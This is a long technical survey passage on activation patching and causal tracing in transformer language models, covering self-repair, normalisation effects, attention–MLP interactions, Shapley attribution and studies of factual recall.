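Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. Replacing the head's output with its output on an unrelated text removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A noising experiment would measure an effect of 0.2, less than half of the head's direct effect.

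"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text instead of a narrow task, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't use an average such as the 70% compensation in the names task to correct noising results elsewhere.

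The formula gives net self-repair. If later sublayers depend on the head's output, removing it also reduces their contributions, and the formula counts that reduction as negative self-repair. Suppose some later sublayers contribute 0.3 less because they depend on the head, while others contribute 0.3 more to compensate. The measured self-repair is zero, even though both effects occurred. A small gap between direct and total effects is therefore weak evidence that the patch did not affect later sublayers.

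#### The final normalisation

Some self-repair happens without any later sublayer. In a parallel model, nothing comes after the last block's attention output except the final normalisation, yet Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of heads in that block too. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything else in the stream. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, the logit changes by

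(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the lost 0.5. Of the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, 91% had a ratio above 1 when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, and all did when it was replaced with zeros. The normalisation may account for about 30% of all the self-repair measured.

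Logit difference follows the same formula but is less vulnerable to this, because the number being enlarged is usually smaller. With an original logit difference of 3 and the same direct effect, the change is 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, close to the −0.5 that the direct effect implies.

Researchers who freeze later sublayers must also decide whether to freeze the scaling factor. If they freeze it, the result matches direct logit attribution exactly; otherwise, the "direct" effect includes the rescaling. Two studies that choose differently can therefore report different direct effects for the same output.

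#### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that "self-repair" is not a reaction to damage, as the term suggests. It attributes the effect to components that already lower the answer's score in the undamaged model, and lower it less when there is less support for the answer to counteract. Two toy circuits show the difference between these explanations. In both, an early output a equals 1 in the clean run, a later output b depends on a, and the score is a + b.

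| Circuit | b | Clean score | Score after removing a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup | 0.4 × (1 − a) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Counterweight | −0.4 × a | 0.6 | 0 |

Removing a lowers the score by 0.6 in both circuits, although its direct effect is 1, so the measured self-repair is 0.4 in each. In the first circuit, b is a backup that is idle in the clean run and provides another route to the answer when a is missing. In the second, b is a counterweight that is already active in the clean run, and removing a leaves the model with no way to produce the answer. Direct attribution in the clean run can distinguish the two circuits, because b contributes 0 in the first and −0.4 in the second.

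The late MLPs in Chinchilla look like counterweights, while the growth of the layer-20 attention output looks more like a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that seven heads in the names task follow its predicted relation between intervention size and response, and all seven are counterweights. Heads that don't follow the relation could still be backups.

#### Correcting for it in noising experiments

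Freezing every later sublayer prevents those sublayers from compensating for the patch, but it also prevents them from using the patched output to produce the behaviour. Freezing therefore measures only the direct effect and can't replace measuring the total effect. Reporting both at least shows where they differ.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how much it helps to search for backups after removing the main components. It ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small, where earlier work on the names task had documented eight backups. It scored each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much that damage grew after the three name movers were removed scored 0.94.

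The same procedure works for whole attention and MLP outputs. The researcher noises the strongest one, repeats the sweep, and looks for outputs whose effect has grown. But growth alone doesn't identify a backup. In the toy circuits, removing b alone leaves the score unchanged in the backup circuit and raises it by 0.4 in the counterweight circuit. With a already gone, removing b lowers the score by 0.4 in the backup circuit and leaves it unchanged in the counterweight circuit. The effect of removing b, measured as the drop in score, has grown by 0.4 in both circuits, so the researcher also needs to check whether the output was idle or opposing the answer before the first removal.

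## From single layers to a claim about all attention or all MLPs

When Meng and colleagues patched attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL one at a time, the effects were "generally negligible". They concluded that the model accumulates the deciding information over several layers, and switched to restoring runs of ten adjacent layers. A claim about all attention or all MLPs requires a similar step from single vectors to a group. There are several ways to take that step, and they can give different answers for the same model.

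### Window patches

A window patch replaces the same kind of output in several adjacent layers at once. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the window plotted at layer l covered layers l − 4 to l + 5. Adding noise to the subject reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring ten MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised it to 15.0% at the best layer, 17, recovering (15.0 − 8.47) / (27.0 − 8.47) = 0.35 of the lost probability. Restoring ten attention outputs at the prompt's last token raised it to 16.5% at layer 32, a recovery of 0.43.

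They also report that the best MLP window reached 23.6% on average. They chose the most successful window and position separately for each prompt, so this average would exceed the 15.0% even if the differences between prompts were random.

Each score measures the effect of patching a whole window of layers, although the researcher plots it at a single layer. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so if only one MLP mattered, ten consecutive points on the curve would rise. The windows also shrink at the ends of the model, to six layers at layer 0 and five at layer 47, which may explain some of the decline towards the edges.

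Zhang and Nanda measured how much of the peak comes from patching the layers together. They patched the MLP outputs at the subject's last token one layer at a time, then added up the single-layer effects within each window. With Meng and colleagues' settings (noise corruption, scored by probability), the peak effect of patching a window's layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of these sums for windows of three, five and ten layers. Across other combinations of score, corruption and window size, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher.

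The sum adds up what each MLP restores while all the others work from corrupted values, whereas the window patch measures what they restore together. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why the window patch could have a larger effect. Patching a whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering through the layers in between, and several layers may jointly complete a step that none can complete alone. The result is more striking because the sum is biased upward. If an early MLP works partly through a later one in the same window, the sum counts that part of the effect twice.

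The probability scale can also produce such a gap. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are −3 and patching each of three MLPs adds 1. Patching one raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, so the three single effects add up to 0.22. Patching all three raises it to 0.50, an effect of 0.45, even though the MLPs don't interact. Zhang and Nanda's comparison also covered logit difference, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

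They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small. A window result also needs a control, because replacing ten vectors may restore a good deal wherever they are. For example, *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies how the labels in a prompt's examples can override the meaning of the text to be classified. The researchers patched all 560 possible sets of three layers in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. Their chosen set, layers 7, 10 and 11, recovered 113.5%, while the average set recovered 18.0% and only 1.4% of sets exceeded 80%. This is good evidence that the chosen layers are unusual, although one other set, layers 7, 8 and 11, recovered 125.4%. A window of three neighbouring layers would have missed both sets, because the layers in each are not all adjacent. GPT-2 XL has about 6.5 billion sets of ten layers, so a researcher would have to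 compare the window with a random sample of them.

### Totals and averages

We can't compare attention with MLPs by adding up the single-component effects in each family, because the effects overlap, as in the one-block model whose recoveries came to 133%. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports single-head effects as fractions of the shift that reinforcement learning causes towards a model's reasoning mode, and warns that they are not additive. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one head has an effect of 44%, but the combined effect of the other heads could be 20% or 100%, not necessarily 56%.

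A researcher can check how far a sum is from the joint effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which studies models of gene activity in cells, computes

R = total effect − sum of the single-component effects

and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the size of R, to allow for chance. What remained was above zero in 10 of 16 pairs of runs, with a median of 72.5% of the total effect. These are not language models, so the size of the discrepancy may not carry over. R can also be large because the list of components is incomplete, which would not be an interaction between them.

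Totals also tend to be larger for the family with more components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Studies often add absolute values so that helpful and harmful components don't cancel. Two heads with effects of +0.5 and −0.4 then contribute 0.9 to the total, while the sublayer that contains them would contribute 0.1. Splitting attention into heads would make no difference if the effects were exactly additive and the researcher added them with their signs.

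Measurement error adds up in the same way. Suppose that no component has any real effect and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The measured effects would average about 0.008 in absolute value, for a total of 1.15 across the heads and 0.10 across the MLPs. Attention would appear to account for 92% of the combined total.

The mean per component corrects for this, since it is 0.008 for both families, but it dilutes the effect of a family in which only a few members contribute. In the names task, Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, so an average over all heads would mostly describe heads outside the circuit. A study that compares heads with MLPs should therefore report the total, the mean and the number of components, because the total and the mean can rank the families differently. If the average head had an effect of 0.01 and the average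 MLP 0.05, the heads would still have the larger total, 1.44 against 0.60. Comparing whole attention outputs with whole MLP outputs avoids most of the problem, because a standard model has the same number of each.

Pooling results across positions can also hide a reversal in whether attention or MLPs matter more. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) patched attention and MLP outputs in small transformers trained on addition, and counted how often each patch changed the predicted digit. Attention patches changed it more often at most positions, but MLP patches changed it more often at the hundreds digit in three of the four model variants. "Attention matters more for addition" fits most of these results but not the hundreds digit in those three variants, so a claim about all attention or all MLPs should name the positions it covers.

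### Patching a whole family at once

Instead of adding up single effects, a researcher can patch every member of a family in one run. For the landmark prompts, the test could cover the final token, "in", in every block up to some block k:

1. Replace all the attention outputs there with clean values, and freeze all the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values.
2. Replace all the MLP outputs with clean values, and freeze all the attention outputs at their corrupted values.
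3. Replace both families with clean values.

The blocks after k run as usual in all three cases.

The freezing in the first run is essential because the MLPs at "in" receive different inputs in the two runs only because of attention. If the attention outputs are all clean and the MLPs are free to respond, the first MLP gets its clean input and returns its clean output, and so does each later MLP. The patch then restores the entire clean stream, and attention alone scores as highly as both families together. This happens in every transformer of this kind, for every matched pair that ends in the same token. A perfect score from patching all attention outputs at the final position while the MLPs are free to respond is therefore no evidence that attention does more than MLPs.

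With freezing, the test has a simple form. If Δ again means the clean value minus the corrupted value, the first two runs add these vectors to the corrupted stream after block k:

attention: Δa₁ + Δa₂ + … + Δa_k

MLPs: Δm₁ + Δm₂ + … + Δm_k

The third run adds both, which gives the clean stream. Its score is therefore already in the residual map from the sweep.

If k is the last block, only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow it. With logit difference as the score, each of the first two recoveries is then the family's total direct effect, and the two add up to 1, apart from the effect of rescaling. The families can interact in other ways only if later sublayers are left to respond to the patch.

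Suppose that k is a middle block and the four runs give these recoveries:

| Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0.5 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0.1 |
| Clean | Clean | 1.0 |

The separate effects add up to 0.6, so the remaining 0.4 appears only when both families are clean. This is the interaction:

interaction = both − attention alone − MLPs alone = 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

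Restoring attention has an effect of 0.5 when the MLP outputs are corrupted and 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 when they are clean. Restoring the MLP outputs has an effect of 0.1 when attention is corrupted and 0.5 when it is clean. A study that measured "the effect of attention" by denoising it would therefore report 0.5, while one that started with both families clean and noised attention would report 0.9.

#### How large interactions get

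*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same relation holds for any patched component. Its noising effect equals its denoising effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. The paper also proves that this interaction can be large only if the patch substantially changes the component's output, the rest of the stream also changes substantially, and the later computation is far from linear.

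Similar prompts should therefore keep interactions small, and their measurements on attention heads are consistent with this. They ranked the heads by noising and by denoising, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical. On GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. In the names task, it was 0.919 when the prompts swapped the two names and 0.509 when three unrelated names replaced them. With unrelated names on GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15.

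A prompt pair with a small interaction can still miss parts of the circuit. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads of the known circuit outside the top 26. These heads help detect the repeated name, but their contribution is almost entirely interaction, so they show up only with the broader change of names.

The same experiments show that a whole family can have a smaller effect than a subset of its members. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the names circuit in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads, it fell by 3.68. The MLPs were not held fixed, and the prompts in this task end in the same token, so the second figure equals the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Noising the circuit alone therefore moves the logit difference past its corrupted value, towards the wrong name.

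The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already noised. The interaction between the two groups is −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52. So whether these heads help with the task depends on the state of the circuit.

With more than two groups, every pair, triple and larger combination can have its own interaction. Twelve MLPs form 4,083 such combinations. A researcher can test a claim about all twelve without measuring each interaction, because the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects equals the sum of the interactions. Finding out which MLPs are responsible for that sum is much harder.

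### Dividing the interaction

The clearest way to report the example is to give all three numbers: attention alone 0.5, MLPs alone 0.1, interaction 0.4. Sometimes a study needs a single share for each family. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, adds the players in every possible order and averages what each one contributes on joining. With two families there are two orders:

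attention = (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7

MLPs = (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3

This is the same as giving each family half of the interaction. The shares always add up to the joint effect, and swapping the names of the families swaps their shares. But the equal split is a convention rather than a result of the experiment. Dividing the interaction of 0.4 in proportion to the separate effects would bring attention's total share to 0.83 and the MLPs' to 0.17.

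The split also discards the information about how the families work together. All three models in this table get the same shares.

| Attention alone | MLPs alone | Both | Interaction | Shapley shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

The families act independently in the first model and partly depend on each other in the second. In the third, attention is sufficient on its own and the MLPs largely duplicate it.

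Published work uses the Shapley value for related questions, usually with smaller players than whole families. The closest case is *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024), which treats each attention and MLP sublayer as a player. It removes sublayers instead of patching them and measures accuracy on six general benchmarks. An exact calculation would require testing every subset of sublayers, so the paper removes at most four neighbouring sublayers at a time. The three most valuable sublayers had 29% to 37.5% of the total value, depending on the model. In both Llama 3 models tested, these included the attention and the MLP of the first block. Removing one of the top sublayers reduced accuracy to about chance.

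That result, like the damage from removing MLP 0 in GPT-2 small, is about what a model needs to function at all, so it is weak evidence about any particular behaviour. The sampling also assumes that distant sublayers interact little, which is doubtful for circuits such as the one for names, where early heads act through much later ones.

Other studies choose different players. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats whole blocks as players to decide how much of each to prune, so it doesn't separate attention from MLPs. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. The single-cell study takes the Shapley value as the standard and calls any departure from it a bias. By that standard, denoising attention in the example has a bias of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, but the 0.5 correctly measures what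 attention does alone.

Adding up the Shapley values of single sublayers brings back the problem with totals. Suppose a behaviour needs two attention outputs and one MLP output, and fails if any of the three is missing. Each output then has a value of 1/3, so attention totals 2/3. If the players are instead the two families, attention and MLPs, each family gets 1/2. To get shares for families, a study should make the families the players, which also takes only four runs.

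### When one layer accounts for a family's effect

A joint patch can also show that one member of a family is responsible for the family's whole effect. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 tiny transformers, each with two blocks, one attention head per block and 4,051 parameters. The training text consisted of groups of three tokens, one for a cause with two possible values and two for its effects. The effects matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's vocabulary. The tokens came in random order, so a model that had seen only effects had to judge which value of the cause was more likely.

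The researchers copied attention outputs at the latest token from a donor run into a base run. The two groups were identical up to that token. Because the models predict several possible tokens, the score compares the full lists of logits:

recovery = (patched − base) · (donor − base) / |donor − base|²

It is 1 if the patch moves the logits all the way to the donor's, and 0 if it doesn't move them along that direction.

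In every model, one attention layer concentrated on particular tokens and the other spread its attention more evenly. Patching the concentrated (sparse) layer recovered a large part of the distinction between the runs, while patching the other recovered almost nothing. Patching both recovered no more than patching the sparse layer alone. Single patches would have missed any effect the other layer had only in combination with the sparse one, but the joint patch rules out such an effect for the distinction tested.

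The sparse layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14. The claim that one attention layer combines the evidence holds in all 45 models, but a claim about "layer 1" would fail in almost a third of them.

The sparse layer's recovery was below 1, and patching the skip connection, which carries the existing stream past the sublayer, recovered 0.469 by itself. The result therefore doesn't show that attention accounts for the whole behaviour. Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that the sparse layer and the skip connection together account for the entire distinction, but they patched each separately. The effects of separate patches need not add up, so patching both at once would be a stronger test. They also left the MLPs unpatched, so the experiment can't show what the MLPs do with the information from attention and the skip connection.

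The skip connection matters here because the runs differ at the patched token itself, so that token's embedding already carries part of the difference. In such cases, the comparison needs a separate entry for the embedding, or its contribution will be attributed to either attention or the MLPs.

Normalisation can also contribute to a behaviour. When two effects point to the same value of the cause, the log-odds of that value should be twice as high as after one effect. In these models, most of the increase came from the final normalisation. The residual stream had a smaller norm after the second effect, so normalisation scaled up the evidence already in it, much as it does in self-repair. That norm depends on the embedding and all the attention and MLP outputs together, so the scaling can't be attributed to attention or the MLPs alone.

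## Factual recall as a test case

The best-known claim that a behaviour depends on MLPs concerns factual recall, such as completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". It comes from causal tracing experiments that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Later studies have tested it on other models and with other interventions, and several dispute parts of it.

### The original measurements

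Meng and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 blocks. They selected 1,000 statements for which the model named the right object before any other capitalised word. Adding noise to the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. The table shows the largest average effects of restoring either one layer of the residual stream or ten layers of attention or MLP outputs.

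| Restored value | Token | Rise in probability (points) | Share of the 18.6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Subject's last | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs | Subject's last | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs | Subject's last | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs | Prompt's last | 8.0 | 43% |

The residual-stream figure of 8.7 points is less certain than the others. According to the paper's appendix, restoring the stream at about layer 15 raised the probability from 8.47% to 15.0%, which would be an effect of 6.5 points.

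As expected, attention had a large effect at the prompt's last token. The new finding was a strong effect at the subject's last token, where MLPs had about four times the effect of attention. Both were patched in windows of the same size, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, the MLP peak is much weaker when the subject is swapped for another one instead of being corrupted with noise.

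### The storage hypothesis

Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that, at the subject's last token, MLPs in the middle layers take in a state that identifies the subject and add properties of it that the model memorised in training. They proposed that these additions build up over several layers, and that attention in later layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. Their freezing experiment supports the claim about MLPs, since clean early states lost their effect when later MLPs couldn't respond to them. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

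To test the idea, they rewrote facts in the model's weights with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The last step of an MLP multiplies a vector of activations k by a matrix W to produce the output m = Wk. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is the key for a subject and m is the stored value. Changing the Space Needle's city to Paris takes three steps.

1. Average k at the subject's last token over a number of short texts that end in "Space Needle".
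2. Search for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. This is an MLP patch with an optimised vector instead of a saved one.
3. Change W so that it maps k to v and disturbs its other outputs as little as possible:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the MLP produces on ordinary text. Multiplying the new W by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required.

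On a question-answering test with 10,000 records, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the requested answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this score is weak evidence that ROME edits the place where the model stored the original fact. A successful edit shows that an MLP *can* hold a fact, but the original may have been elsewhere.

### Stronger early attention in other models

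Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. They adjusted the noise to the size of each model's embeddings and dropped prompts for which the larger model gave a different object. The main pattern held, as MLPs had a large effect at the subject's last token and attention had a large effect at the end of the prompt. It also held in two smaller versions of GPT-2, although the peak layers varied.

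However, attention in the first few layers at the subject's last token mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues offered two explanations. Attention weights might store more of the facts in these models. Or, because the models have fewer layers (28 and 44, against 48), they might have to gather the subject's name in one or two layers instead of over several.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. Early MLPs had the largest effects at the subject's last token in most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen 2.5 models, attention in the earliest layers also had a large effect, which was more prominent than the MLP effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen or Llama models with further training, kept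 the pattern of their original model.

The number of layers doesn't explain this. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B both have 28 layers, but only the Qwen model showed a clear effect from early attention. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, the number of heads, the type of attention and vocabulary size, and none of these separated the two groups.

They next froze the layers in which each family's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

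| Model | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues see a contradiction because restoring early attention in Qwen scores highly, yet freezing attention has little effect. They conclude that freezing fails to suppress attention properly. But the two results may measure different things. As in GPT-J, early attention may supply something that later MLPs need, in which case restoring it would score highly even though the MLPs do most of the computation after that. The 84% in the last column is consistent with this explanation.

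In a third experiment, Choe and colleagues set attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then measured what share of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this share substantially in Qwen and in the small DeepSeek model, so early attention is necessary in those models. They conclude that these models store many facts in attention, but the result would be the same if attention only prepared the input for MLPs that store the facts. The results also didn't divide neatly by model family. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoration pointed to MLPs while zeroing pointed to attention.

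Early attention in Qwen must do more than join the pieces of a name, which is the role that follow-up work on GPT-J suggested. Choe and colleagues tried 100 prompts whose subjects fill a single token, leaving no pieces to join, and the effect of early attention remained. What else it contributes in these models is unclear.

### How attention picks out the answer

In many prompts, late attention probably has to do more than the copying described by the storage hypothesis. When the model processes the last token of "Beats Music", it has not yet reached the words "is owned by". Its state at that token is the same whether the words that follow concern the owner or the founder, so a later step must select the right property.

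Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each. They stopped the prompt's last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, instead of replacing outputs, in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. The last token therefore seems to take in the question before it takes in the subject. This held whichever of the two came first in the sentence.

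They then examined what information the model had gathered at the subject's last token. Multiplying the hidden state there by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they scored the average of the subject's token embeddings instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. This is a rough measure of knowledge, since the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

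Geva and colleagues set sublayer outputs at the subject to zero, ten layers at a time, and found that early MLPs were the main source of these related words. This supports the view that MLPs retrieve information about the subject, though Geva and colleagues place this retrieval in lower layers than Meng and colleagues did.

Their findings about late attention fit the original account less well. In about 70% of predictions, attention sublayers in the upper layers extracted the answer, and the weights of individual heads often mapped subjects to their properties. If a head's weights turn a representation of Beats Music into one of Apple, part of the fact is in the attention weights. Patching the whole attention output at the last token would give a high score whether the head copied a finished answer or produced it, so the original measurements couldn't distinguish the two.

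### The same test on grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied causal tracing to grammatical agreement in GPT-2 XL. Their grammar tasks include matching a noun to its determiner, as in "that grocery store" rather than "that grocery stores". They no longer saw the separation between early MLPs and late attention.

On its own, this result doesn't count against the storage hypothesis. Agreement may not require a memory lookup, so we would expect a different pattern under the hypothesis. But Niu and colleagues report that many individual factual prompts lack the separation too. This is more damaging, because a division of labour that appears clearly only in some prompts is poor grounds for a general rule. The size of the problem is hard to assess, though, because they judge the absence from heat maps and don't count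 how many facts show the separation.

Niu and colleagues also question whether what MLPs store should be called "knowledge". They searched BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, using a gradient-based method that earlier researchers had designed to find single MLP neurons linked to facts. The method found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones, much as it finds neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, but it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which tends to occur with plural nouns but can also describe a singular one. Across the tests they report, switching off such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. They conclude that MLPs hold patterns of which words occur together. They studied single neurons in a different kind of model, so their results are weak evidence about the combined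 output of ten MLPs in GPT-2 XL.

Their tests of ROME bear more directly on the original claim. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. ROME changed the direct answer for 99.8% of prompts about capitals, but scores on reversed statements and synonyms were much lower.

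These failures show that a single edit doesn't make all of the model's related answers consistent with the new fact. They are less surprising if an MLP works as a key–value memory. ROME writes a new value for the key "Canada", while a prompt that begins with "Ottawa" uses another key, whose value the edit is designed to preserve. The results are therefore stronger evidence against calling these memories knowledge in the everyday sense than against the idea that MLPs perform lookups.

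### Patching effects and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose which layers to edit, and treated successful edits as support for the tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing and editing results agree for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in five-layer windows to find where the patching effect was large, then applied ROME at nine layers. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their largest patching effect elsewhere, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

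They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 has a rewrite score of 0.97 / 0.98 = 0.99. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, facts with a large patching effect at a layer should have higher rewrite scores when ROME edits that layer. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation between patching effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the patching effect raised this only to 94.8%.

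The case is somewhat weaker than these ROME figures suggest. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation that layer choice explains must come from failures at the last layer. At the other layers, nearly every edit succeeds, so no measurement could predict success well.

The wider set of experiments is more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems:

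- inserting a false fact
- restoring the answer the model gives for a noisy subject
- erasing a fact
- strengthening a fact
- making the model give the right answer even though the subject is noisy.

Across these problems, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the patching effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the rest. The link was clearest in the last problem, which copies the set-up of causal tracing, but the patching effect added only about 3 points there. Patching scores for individual facts are therefore almost no use for choosing an editing layer.

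The implications for the storage hypothesis are less clear. Hase and colleagues themselves defend causal tracing as a way to find where representations carry factual information during a normal run. A successful edit shows that changing one layer is enough to alter the answer, but the edit may override information that other layers have added. They also credit tracing with identifying the right token, because ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at others.

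Another defence is that the results are compatible with part of the original hypothesis, Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. If they are, edits should succeed in many layers, including layers that don't hold the fact. But the results also remove a main argument for the hypothesis, because a successful edit no longer confirms that tracing found the right layer.

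Niu and colleagues accept the mismatch but reject Hase and colleagues' conclusion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people control it. They argue that editing falls short because it changes only MLP weights, and that a fuller account that includes attention would lead to better methods. Neither paper tests this. Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLPs, so the dispute is about which MLP layers matter, and resolving it wouldn't show whether MLPs matter more than attention.

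### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (June 2026) examine how many layers a model needs to recall a fact, and whether it always needs the same ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they took 2,000 correctly answered prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. An example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

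They first looked for the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. They took the residual stream at the name's tokens after a given layer and copied it into all later layers, so that it couldn't change any further. They then recorded the earliest layer for which the model still answered correctly. With layers numbered from 0, this layer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

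Next they searched for the layers the model needs before that point. In each trial, the name's state passed only through a chosen set of layers, going straight from the output of one to the input of the next. The skipped layers processed values from a run about another person, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, so any token that attended to the name in those layers received information about the wrong person. The search started from the embedding and at each step jumped as far ahead as it could while the model still answered "German". The resulting set of layers is called a path.

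The researchers then repeated the search but allowed the path to continue past the original stopping point, and they often found an alternative path for the same fact.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80% | 83% |
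| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average final layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

There is strong evidence that retrieval is distributed, since the great majority of facts needed more than one layer. The evidence that it is non-contiguous is good for Qwen but weaker for Llama, where two-thirds of the main paths used every layer up to their end and the average path skipped only 0.7 layers.

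The alternative paths suggest redundancy, since they work when the experiment forces the model to use them. But Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use them in a normal run. Some layers can still substitute for others. For about a third of prompts in each model, joining the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one gave another working path. The search may also have missed paths, because it tests one jump at a time rather than all combinations.

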